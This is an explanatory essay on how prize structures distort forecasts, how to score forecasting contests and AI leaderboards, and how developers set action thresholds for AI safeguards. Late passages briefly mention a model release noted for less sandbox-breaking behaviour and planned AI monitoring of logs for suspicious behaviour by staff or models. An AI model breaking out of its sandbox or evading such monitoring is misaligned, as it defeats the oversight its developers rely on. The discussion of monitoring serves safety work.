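The best forecaster in a competition may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only by forecasting above 90% or below 10%, which raises her chance from zero to a half.

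Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. If a well-calibrated forecaster reports 90% for every event they believe is 80% likely, only about 80% of those events will happen, and the forecaster will look overconfident even though their beliefs were accurate. A decision maker can correct for the exaggeration only if they know roughly how much each forecaster cares about winning.

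### Standing apart from the crowd

With many contestants, the number of people who share a winning forecast starts to matter. Marinovic and colleagues model a very large contest in which the closest forecasts split the prize. The expected payoff from a forecast *f* is proportional to

(chance that *f* turns out to be right) / (number of rivals who would also be right at *f*)

In a competition, the forecaster from the reputational model would still have an honest forecast of 20, halfway between the public estimate of 10 and an equally precise private signal of 30. Moving slightly above 20 hardly changes the chance of being right, because a bell curve is flat at its peak. But there are steadily fewer rivals further from the public estimate, so the forecaster gains by going above 20. Once everyone does this, each person gives their private signal a weight of about 0.62 instead of the honest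 0.5, and this forecaster reports 22.4.

Contestants can have a reason to misreport even when they all agree. Suppose a hundred people know that an AI accident has a 5% chance, and the best Brier score wins, with ties sharing the prize. If 95 of them report 0% and five report 100%, each of the 95 has a 0.95/95 = 1% chance of the prize, and each of the five has a 0.05/5 = 1% chance. Nobody can do better by changing their report, and anyone who honestly said 5% would be certain to lose. The average report is still 5%, but the individual reports look like a dispute between people who dismiss the risk and people who are sure of disaster. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) also finds strategic misreporting in contests with several events where all contestants share the same belief.

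Some successful contestants have said that they do this. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the density of competitors with similar predictions. That is almost exactly the payoff in the model. The entry form had told contestants that dishonest answers gave no strategic advantage. *Who predicted 2022* (Alexander, 2023) reports that the eighth-placed entrant, Zach Stein-Perlman, called this "totally false" and admitted to accepting a slightly worse expected score for a better chance of doing very well.

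The best-documented case comes from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* reports that the statistician Andrew Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors to win Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the American college basketball tournament. A blog post, *wisdom of week 20* (2017), reproduces Landgraf's account of the method. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of rivals' submissions, simulated both 10,000 times, and chose the entry that most often finished in the top five, where the prizes were. Landgraf estimated that submitting honest probabilities would have given a 15% chance of a prize, and that the optimised submission gave a 25% chance. The comparison overstates the strategy's benefit because the 25% came from two entries. One win also can't show how much modelling rivals contributed.

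### Why a leader may hedge

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that these problems do not generally fade as the number of questions grows. Some forecasters and researchers have assumed that they do, because luck averages out and the most accurate person wins. But a forecaster who is far ahead may gain by hedging, which means moving their reported forecasts towards their rivals'. Similarly, a football team with a comfortable lead slows the game down because it has little to gain from more goals and something to lose from a run of bad luck.

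In their example, one forecaster knows which outcome of each question is likelier and that its probability is 90%. The rivals know nothing and report about 50%. If the leader reports *r* for the likelier outcome every time, they beat a rival at 50% when the share of likelier outcomes that actually happen is above

(*r* + 0.5) / 2

An honest leader, who reports 0.9, needs the likelier outcome to happen on more than 70% of the questions to win. A leader who hedges by reporting 0.7 needs only 60%, and so wins whenever honesty would have won, plus in some other cases. On 32 questions, that means 20 likelier outcomes instead of 23. Monroe and colleagues prove that for 32 questions or more, reporting 0.7 beats any set of reports within about 0.04 of the leader's beliefs, provided the rivals are also close to honest.

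The incentive to hedge is tiny in this case, however. With 32 questions, hedging reduces the leader's chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. Hedging helps more when the lead is less secure. If there are 21 questions and the more likely outcome of each has a probability of 70%, reporting 60% instead of 70% raises the leader's chance of winning from 85% to 93%.

Reporting 51% would do even better, winning 97% of the time, but only while the rivals stay at 50%. Rivals who expected the leader to report a number so close to theirs would have a reason to change their own. So the result shows that near-honest reporting is unstable here, but not that leaders will settle on 0.7. Nobody has worked out what everyone would do in a long contest of this kind.

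Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are closely matched, so that each thinks their chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%, and if they are unsure enough about the outcomes and each other's reports. Each extra bit of score then adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so the best way for contestants to win is to maximise their expected score, which they do by reporting honestly.

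These conditions are easily broken. Adding questions helps by making the total score more uncertain, but it also widens the gap between the better forecaster and the worse one until the contest is no longer close. With three or more contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, so even skilled forecasters have a reason to gamble. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that in a typical contest, with a group of good forecasters and many weaker ones, those at the top will therefore exaggerate as well as those at the bottom.

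### Reputation and rank together

Most forecasters care about both looking well informed and coming first. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model, in which θ measures how much reputation matters relative to the contest. For a public estimate and a private signal of equal precision, with θ measured in units of their typical error, the weight a forecaster gives to the signal works out as

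(√(5 − 4θ) − 1) / 2

| θ | Weight on own signal | Report by someone who believes 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (only the contest matters) | 0.62 | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 17.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 11.8 |

Forecasters are exactly honest only at θ = 0.25, where the wish to stand out cancels the wish to look sound. Economists call this a knife-edge case, because any change in the prize or the audience upsets the balance. Small changes distort reports only slightly, though, and reports stay within about half a unit of 20 for any θ between 0.2 and 0.3. As θ approaches 1, reports move towards the public estimate and convey almost nothing. Beyond that point forecasters can credibly give only vague reports, as in the purely reputational model.

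Evidence on which motive dominates is mixed even for stock analysts, whom economists have studied for decades. Two studies reviewed by Marinovic and colleagues found exaggeration in earnings forecasts. A third found that share prices react more strongly to recommendations far from the consensus, as one would expect if investors believe that analysts usually herd.

The same researcher might exaggerate a risk in a tournament with a leaderboard and play it down in a signed statement to journalists, without changing their beliefs. Anyone comparing the two estimates needs to know the incentives in each setting.

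### When exaggeration improves the average

Exaggeration can help someone who only wants the group's average. Forecasters in a contest rely less on the public estimate, so their average contains less of that estimate's error than an average of honest forecasts does. If the public estimate and each private signal have a typical error of 10, the average of a very large number of honest forecasts has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 14.6 for contest forecasts.

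*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) proved a general version of this result for contests to forecast a quantity, where the closest forecast wins and each contestant has one signal shared by everyone and one private signal. As the private signals become more closely correlated, contestants start to randomise their reports, but they still exaggerate and the average forecast still improves.

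The advantage is only over a simple average of honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the best methods of combining forecasts, such as extremising, consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can make full use of honest reports. An organiser who extremises forecasts that contestants have already exaggerated risks correcting for the same thing twice. Averaging also doesn't correct the exaggeration in Dana and Erik's forecasts, since both report 100% while their honest beliefs average 85%. Nor does it show what a particular expert thinks.

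### What honest competitions cost

Paying every forecaster according to their own score restores the incentive to report honestly, at least for people who care only about the money. Organisers rarely do this outside laboratories. A single large prize attracts more publicity than many small payments and is easier to administer. Paying by score also gives forecasters little reason to take care over small probabilities, because the Brier score barely penalises misreporting them.

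Witkowski and colleagues keep the single prize but award it by a weighted lottery. For one question and *n* forecasters, it works like this:

1. Once the outcome is known, give each forecaster points equal to one minus their Brier score.
2. Start everyone with an equal chance of winning, 1/*n*.
3. Adjust each person's chance by 1/*n* times the difference between their points and the average points of the others.
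4. Draw the winner at random using those chances.

If the event happens, Alice, Bob and Charlie get 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19 points, and their chances of winning are 38.7%, 50.7% and 10.7%. If it doesn't, Bob and Charlie swap points and chances. Alice therefore has a 38.7% chance overall and the others have 30.7% each, so the best forecaster is now the most likely to win. Contestants do best by reporting honestly because they can't change the others' points and can only maximise their own. Dana, facing Erik's 90%, would expect to win 50.5% of the time by honestly reporting 80%, and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

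When a competition has several questions, the organiser can hold a lottery on each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Contestants still do best by reporting their true forecasts if they think the questions are independent. That assumption is doubtful for AI, where one burst of progress can settle many questions at once. Holding a single lottery on one randomly chosen question keeps contestants honest even when the questions are related, but with *n* contestants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*. With 100 contestants, a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

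The main drawback of the lotteries is that luck affects who wins. Suppose an organiser with a hundred contestants wants 95% confidence that the winner's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best contestant's. The bounds that Frongillo and colleagues prove guarantee this with about 1,500 questions in an ordinary contest, if everyone is honest, and about 440,000 in the lotteries. These bounds cover the worst case, so fewer questions may be enough, but only 38 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk have resolved. Frongillo and colleagues also designed a compromise in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with the total score. It keeps reports close to beliefs, though not exactly honest, and the number of questions it needs grows with the number of contestants about as slowly as in an ordinary contest.

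Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used either idea, and think the element of chance is one important reason. But Witkowski and colleagues prove that a competition needs some randomness if honesty is always to be strictly better than every alternative. Without randomness, a contestant's report either wins or loses for each set of outcomes, so many different reports must lead to identical results, and the honest one can't be strictly better than all of them.

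*Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) proposes another approach, which is to pay each forecaster the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's. This preserves the incentive to be honest and fixes the organiser's budget, but forecasters who do worse than average have to pay, so those who expect to be below average may not take part. The method also works only if forecasters are paid according to their relative scores. If the organiser instead gives a prize for the highest relative score, the ranking is the same as with ordinary scores, so forecasters have the same incentive to exaggerate.

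Srinivasan and colleagues score each forecast by its distance from the average forecast of the people who were most accurate on all the other questions, instead of by its distance from the outcome. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% gets a poor Brier score of 0.88. If the best forecasters averaged 4%, that person's error under the new method is only 0.0004. The new method predicted people's accuracy on unseen questions better than the usual score did in both past competitions tested, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions.

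The theoretical result for this method concerns an ideal contest that scores forecasters against the true probability, and it assumes that their errors are independent. It does not prove that the method makes people honest. If the most accurate forecasters share an error, the method penalises a dissenter who is right. It would therefore be a poor way to judge minority views about AI, where shared error is one of the main reasons for dissent.

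Organizers can also easily reduce this distortion by hiding the standings until the end. Contestants who don't know that they are far ahead or far behind have less reason to hedge or gamble.

### Reading AI forecasting leaderboards

AI forecasting systems can reach the top of a leaderboard through the same kind of gamble, without anyone intending it. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions whose answers mostly depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each question has a 90% chance of "yes" if one party wins and 10% if the other does. A system that answers 50%, the correct probability, gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. One that assumes the first party will win, and answers 90%, averages 0.09 if it does and 0.73 if it doesn't. Its expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but it beats the first system half the time.

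If a leaderboard compares dozens of systems with different biases, one of them has probably made the right assumption by luck. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that current systems benefit from such luck, and the models they had studied were too inconsistent to keep to one assumption across many questions. The best check is to retest the leader on questions from another period, with a different forecast date, so that different events determine the answers.

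Sampling luck also distorts rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) audited several families of AI benchmarks and found that top scores tend to be inflated, because ranking noisy scores selects for luck as well as ability. The record on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than the estimated inflation from luck in the current leaders' scores. A small lead on a forecasting leaderboard could also be due to luck.

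The choice of scoring rule matters too, because developers can train models on it directly. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained forecasting models with five proper scoring rules. All five rules reward honesty in theory, and the models differed little in overall accuracy. But the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on a logarithmic score had the best calibration. So a model that leads under one rule may not be the best choice for someone who cares about another kind of error.

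In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. A high rank on that benchmark is reasonable evidence of skill at extending conflict statistics, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a new kind of AI accident.

### Risks that no tournament can score in time

Average Brier scores give little credit for predicting rare events well. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the toss-ups averages about 0.1, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. An evaluator who used this ranking to find people who can foresee unusual disasters would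 choose the second forecaster over the first.

Calibration can mislead as well. If a hundred cardinals could become pope, someone who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is less well calibrated on those hundred questions, but their forecast is far more useful.

Even a contest made up entirely of rare risks would need hundreds of questions to identify the more accurate forecaster reliably. Suppose every event has a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. After 100 independent questions, the accurate forecaster has the better total score only about 74% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 400 questions. Forecasts of AI risk often differ by a factor of three, but there aren't hundreds of independent potential AI catastrophes to ask about.

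The organiser has to award the prizes long before a question about 2100 resolves, so contestants' ranks depend entirely on the short-range questions. The contest therefore gives them no reason to exaggerate their answers about 2100, but no reason to be careful or honest either. They may still face reputational pressure.

Organisers should probably keep questions about 2100 out of the ranking and pay people a fixed fee for the time they spend on them, though this encourages effort without rewarding accuracy. The alternative is to score these answers against those of the people who did best on the resolved questions, but in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. The standard would therefore depend largely on which opinions the most accurate few happened to hold, and contestants who guessed those opinions would be rewarded for agreeing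 with them.

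## Acting on a disputed probability

A developer that must decide this month whether to release a model can't wait until 2100 to find out whose forecast was right. Often it doesn't need to know, because many decisions depend only on whether a risk is above or below a certain level, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may still agree about that.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, so the precaution is worth its price if *pL* is greater than *C*, which means

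*p* > *C* / *L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold. For a precaution that costs $30 million and a loss of $1 billion, it is 3%.

Most precautions only partly work. If this one removes a fraction *e* of the expected loss, it saves *epL*, and the threshold becomes *C*/(*eL*). A safeguard that prevents three-quarters of the expected loss therefore has a threshold of 4% instead of 3%. A safeguard that prevents almost none of the loss may not be worth adopting, however likely the disaster is. So even a high probability of catastrophe doesn't justify a particular policy without an estimate of how much that policy would help.

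The formula needs the probability without the precaution, but forecasters often don't say whether their estimates assume the precaution. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from building AI depends heavily on what developers do, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A forecaster who says 3% may be assuming that the company will install the safeguard, in which case the risk without it is 12%. Anyone who compared the 3% with the 4% threshold would then drop the safeguard, even though the 3% depends on it.

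Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is also no worse than a certain loss of $10 million. But a company that the larger loss would bankrupt, or a society that couldn't recover from it, can reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, which lowers the threshold.

### How much weight the minority view needs

Take the safeguard with the 4% threshold, and suppose that most experts put the risk at 1% while a minority put it at 10%. If the majority is right, the safeguard is a waste of money, and if the minority is right, it is a bargain. Let *w* be the chance that the minority is right. The overall probability is

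10% × *w* + 1% × (1 − *w*) = 1% + 9% × *w*

This is above 4% when *w* is more than a third. Someone who gives the minority view a 40% chance should therefore buy the safeguard, even though they think the majority is probably right.

The break-even point is a third, rather than a half, because the two mistakes have different costs. If the minority is right, the $30 million safeguard would save $75 million, so going without it loses $45 million. If the majority is right, it would save only $7.5 million, so buying it loses $22.5 million. The first mistake costs twice as much, so the company should buy the safeguard unless the majority is more than twice as likely as the minority to be right.

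| Action threshold | Weight the minority view needs before the precaution is worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | None, because the majority's 1% is already enough |
| 2% | 11% |
| 4% | 33% |
| 7% | 67% |
| 15% | No weight is enough, because even 10% is too low |

At thresholds of 0.5% and 15%, the dispute does not affect the decision, so the company would gain nothing by commissioning another expert survey.

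Averaging the two estimates in log odds, as in the earlier examples of pooling, would raise the break-even weight from 33% to 59%. That method works well when the estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing, so that a figure in between is a better guess than either. Ordinary averaging works better when the uncertainty is over which of two accounts is right, one implying a risk of 1% and the other 10%. Disputes about AI are usually closer to the second case, since the two sides disagree about questions like whether training gives systems goals of their own. It is best to choose the method before finding out which decision it favours.

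Deferring to experts can greatly change a belief without changing what someone should do. The evaluator who estimated 25% from their own evidence, then lowered it to 6% after hearing the experts, would buy this safeguard at either probability.

### One belief, five payoffs

The incentives for reporting a risk can be largely unrelated to the incentives for handling it well. For example, a forecaster's all-things-considered estimate might be 5% when the consensus is 1% and the threshold is still 4%.

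| Source of the forecaster's payoff | Best choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own Brier score | Report 5% | Honest reports have the best expected score |
| A reputation for being well informed | Report perhaps 2%, or avoid giving a number | An estimate close to the consensus looks better informed |
| Beating one rival who reports 1% | Report 0% | This wins unless the event happens, so 95% of the time |
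| A prize shared by the best of many, with 100 rivals who all report 0% | Report 100% | This wins the whole prize 5% of the time, while joining the others earns under 1% of it on average |
| Keeping losses low | Buy the safeguard | 5% is above 4% |

The forecaster's belief is the same in every row. A company that took the 2% or the 0% at face value would skip a safeguard that the forecaster thinks it should buy, while one that took the 100% at face value would pay for almost any safeguard.

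Refusing to give a number can be the safest choice for someone with a reputation to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, said at a panel that famous forecasters who give explicit probabilities can at best keep their status, and more often risk losing it (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). They prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is above or below a threshold of 50%.

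Decisions also need to be judged differently from forecasts. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official on the same panel, judges disaster management by the harm it avoids, so 4,000 deaths count as a success if there would otherwise have been 100,000. With a rare risk, though, there is usually no visible harm to avoid. If a company buys safeguards against twenty independent 5% risks, about nineteen of the disasters wouldn't have happened even without the safeguards, and most of the purchases will look wasteful in hindsight. The fair test is whether each purchase was worth its price given what the company knew at the time.

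### Why high stakes don't justify a higher number

Someone who believes a risk is 1% has enough reason to act if the threshold for acting is 0.5%. They may still be tempted to say the risk is 10%, because 1% sounds small and they want others to take the danger seriously.

Raising a probability estimate because the possible loss is large counts the stakes twice, since the size of the loss has already lowered the threshold for taking a precaution. The inflated figure can then distort other decisions. If it exceeds 8%, a colleague who uses that threshold for cancelling the whole product will cancel it because of a number that its author doesn't believe. Likewise, someone who believes the risk is 1% but thinks a precaution is too expensive should say both things rather than lower their estimate.

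### Waiting for better evidence

Suppose the company gives the minority view a third of the weight, so that buying the $30 million safeguard and going without it are equally good. Before releasing the model, it could pay for a study that will reveal which side is right. One time in three, the study would show that the minority is right, and the company would buy the safeguard and come out $45 million ahead. Otherwise it would not buy the safeguard. The study is therefore worth up to $15 million.

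Real tests are less reliable than the perfect study. If a test raises an alarm 80% of the time when the minority is right and 20% of the time when the majority is right, an alarm raises the overall risk from 4% to 7%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 2%. The company would buy the safeguard only after an alarm, and the test would be worth $9 million. With a threshold of 0.5% or 15%, neither the test nor the perfect study would be worth anything, because no result could change the decision.

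These figures assume that no harm can occur during the study. If the model is already in use and the perfect study takes up half of the period at risk, a safeguard installed afterwards can prevent only half as much harm. The study's value then drops from $15 million to $2.5 million. If the study takes 60% of the period or longer, it is worth nothing. Delaying the release avoids this problem, but the company and its customers must wait for the model.

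The company can switch off a filter that proves unnecessary, but it can't undo an epidemic. This also favours installing the safeguard first and gathering evidence while it is in place.

### How much evidence is enough

Developers often publish a verdict, such as "the model has not crossed the threshold", instead of a probability. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether reaching such a verdict requires a value judgement. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

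Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people, who face different losses, decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict on it could serve both purposes. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that a scientist who states a probability still accepts the hypothesis that the evidence supports that probability. Jeffrey's defenders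 think this confuses having a degree of confidence with accepting a claim about it.

Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that value judgements can come in much earlier. Pathologists who examined the livers of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which growths were cancerous. Counting the doubtful growths as cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting them as harmless could leave people unprotected. The choice affects the data others later use to calculate a probability. AI evaluators face the same kind of choice when they grade a model's half-correct answer to a question about making a pathogen.

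Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a conclusion to be true or useful is never evidence for it. Likewise, developers and evaluators may choose to act on a low probability of harm, but wanting to act is no reason to raise their estimate of that probability. They can follow most of Jeffrey's advice by publishing probabilities alongside their verdicts, and address much of Douglas's concern by publishing how they graded the doubtful cases.

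### What the public has authority over

Someone still has to decide how bad a loss is and how much people should give up to avoid it. Work by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that ordinary people can disagree with experts about this without being wrong about the probabilities. In surveys that Slovic reviewed in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet lay people in this research expected nuclear power to kill very few people in an average year. They rated it as risky because an accident could be catastrophic, they had no control over it, and they dreaded it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than lay people's did.

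In the formula, those lay people put a higher value on *L*. They have as much right to do this as anyone, since they would suffer the loss. If the public regards the loss in the running example as five times as bad as the company does, the safeguard's threshold falls from 4% to 0.8%. The majority's estimate of 1% is then high enough to justify the safeguard, so the dispute between the experts no longer affects the decision.

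Companies also have a reason to set *L* too low. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage, but the company could lose at most $1 billion before going bankrupt, a threshold based on its own losses is ten times too high for everyone else.

The public has no similar authority over *p*. Slovic and colleagues also found that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimate deaths from common diseases such as diabetes. A poll that finds 27% of voters think extinction is likely gives a company little reason to raise its estimate. Pollsters could help more by asking what sacrifices, such as a year's delay in new medicines, people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

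### Precautions for models that developers couldn't clear

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. This standard, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, included filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said at the time that its policy required the standard for any model that had reached a capability threshold, and for any model that it couldn't yet show to be far enough below one. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

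Anthropic had begun preparing the protections earlier. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's full report, Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need them, but Anthropic expected that near-future models might. Releasing Opus 4 under the higher standard also let its staff practise running the protections before they were essential.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, which requires extra safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

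The arithmetic supports both companies' decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would halve the chance that the model leads to an epidemic doing $1 trillion of damage. They are then worth their cost if that chance is above 0.01% a year. Someone who puts it at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% should both want the safeguards. In the later trial, AI gave novices in a laboratory no clear advantage, but that doesn't make either decision a mistake, because neither company had the result when it decided.

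Such safeguards have drawbacks that users notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters for biology, cybersecurity and AI development sent roughly 5% of ordinary requests to an older model, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had designed the filters to miss as few dangerous requests as possible, so they also caught many harmless ones. Mowshowitz found this tolerable, reasoning that Anthropic wouldn't have released the model without the filters and users would then have had the older model for every request.

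By November, Anthropic had reduced the burden its filters placed on users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If blocked requests account for most of the burden, a 40% reduction lowers the action threshold by nearly 40% too, so the more precise filters are justified at risks that were previously too small.

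### A threshold met on expectation

Some evidence about AI arrives too late to be useful, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for this in its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

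A doubled rate means two years' progress in one. If a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, through better methods and more computing power, a doubled rate would make it 81 times as effective in the same time. The baseline must be at least as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic saw over three or more generations of models without much help from AI. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

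On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had observed in current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said that model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

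Zinner also explains why expectations need to count. By the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in a revision a week later it admitted that this had already happened. A company that insists on observed results may get them too late to act, as it would if it commissioned a study lasting most of the period at risk.

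The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation. As Zinner notes, Anthropic didn't identify the future models in its filing or give a size or date for the acceleration. Anthropic also kept its forecasts for future models out of the public assessment by METR, which thought the company had earlier understated the acceleration. Someone who trusts Anthropic can use its announcement as evidence, but they can't tell how strong that evidence is.

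Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 had already met the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a central estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as the baseline, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits of the trend, the figure was 2 or more. The repeated fits capture only some of the uncertainty, so the real probability of a doubling could be higher or lower than 32%. A 32% probability is too low if the rule is to act when a doubling is more likely than not, but easily high enough if the rule is to act unless the company can rule a doubling out, the kind of rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy on weapons. Mowshowitz and Anthropic could accept all these numbers and still disagree because, in line with Rudner's argument, the numbers don't determine which mistake is worse.

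Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold support using the more cautious rule. The company intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. These measures cost far less than halting development, so a fairly low probability can justify them. The policy's company plan for this threshold doesn't include a pause. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, covers Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model, which the company described as a voluntary step.

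### The higher biology threshold

Anthropic also decided in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons whose consequences could be at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A well-funded team would now have to recruit a world-leading specialist to develop such a weapon, and there may be only a few hundred of these specialists. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can take the specialist's place.

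The evidence was mixed. In one exercise, 32 people used the model on two demanding scientific problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other involving rare-earth elements. Of these, 27 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated the originality of small variations on existing work.

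Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the threshold but doubts that this method would give advance warning of one that will. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic hasn't said what score would have changed its mind. This is a serious weakness because, as with the $9 million test, a test has value for a decision only if some result would change that decision. A company that can't name such a result doesn't know what its test is worth. Naming the result in advance also makes it harder to explain away an awkward score in the days before a release.

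A developer can also change how a risk threshold is defined. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz worries that the new wording of the higher threshold covers only models that replace scarce experts, when there may be other routes to a new weapon. Mowshowitz still takes such thresholds seriously, but no longer literally. He expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a seemingly harmless model crosses it, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it doesn't cross one. Mowshowitz thinks companies' judgement has been good enough so far, but outsiders can predict little about what a company will do next from thresholds it applies this flexibly.

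The August report divides the risk from misaligned models into the probability of a problem, the harm it would do and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This is the same calculation as *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*). Mowshowitz accepts that the formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. Still, even rough figures would help readers see which of the three they disagree with.

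Fable 5.2, the version for general use, blocks most biology research tasks regardless of the November verdict, so the verdict mattered less than it might seem. Crossing the higher threshold would have committed Anthropic to extending its safeguards to more kinds of request and to sharing the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), object to any use of numbers like these in policy decisions. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good personal record, and that none of these is available for human extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand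 the physics of large ones. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and the reasons they gave were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a forecaster's record can't, in practice, reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better, an organiser would need about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion with the Brier score.

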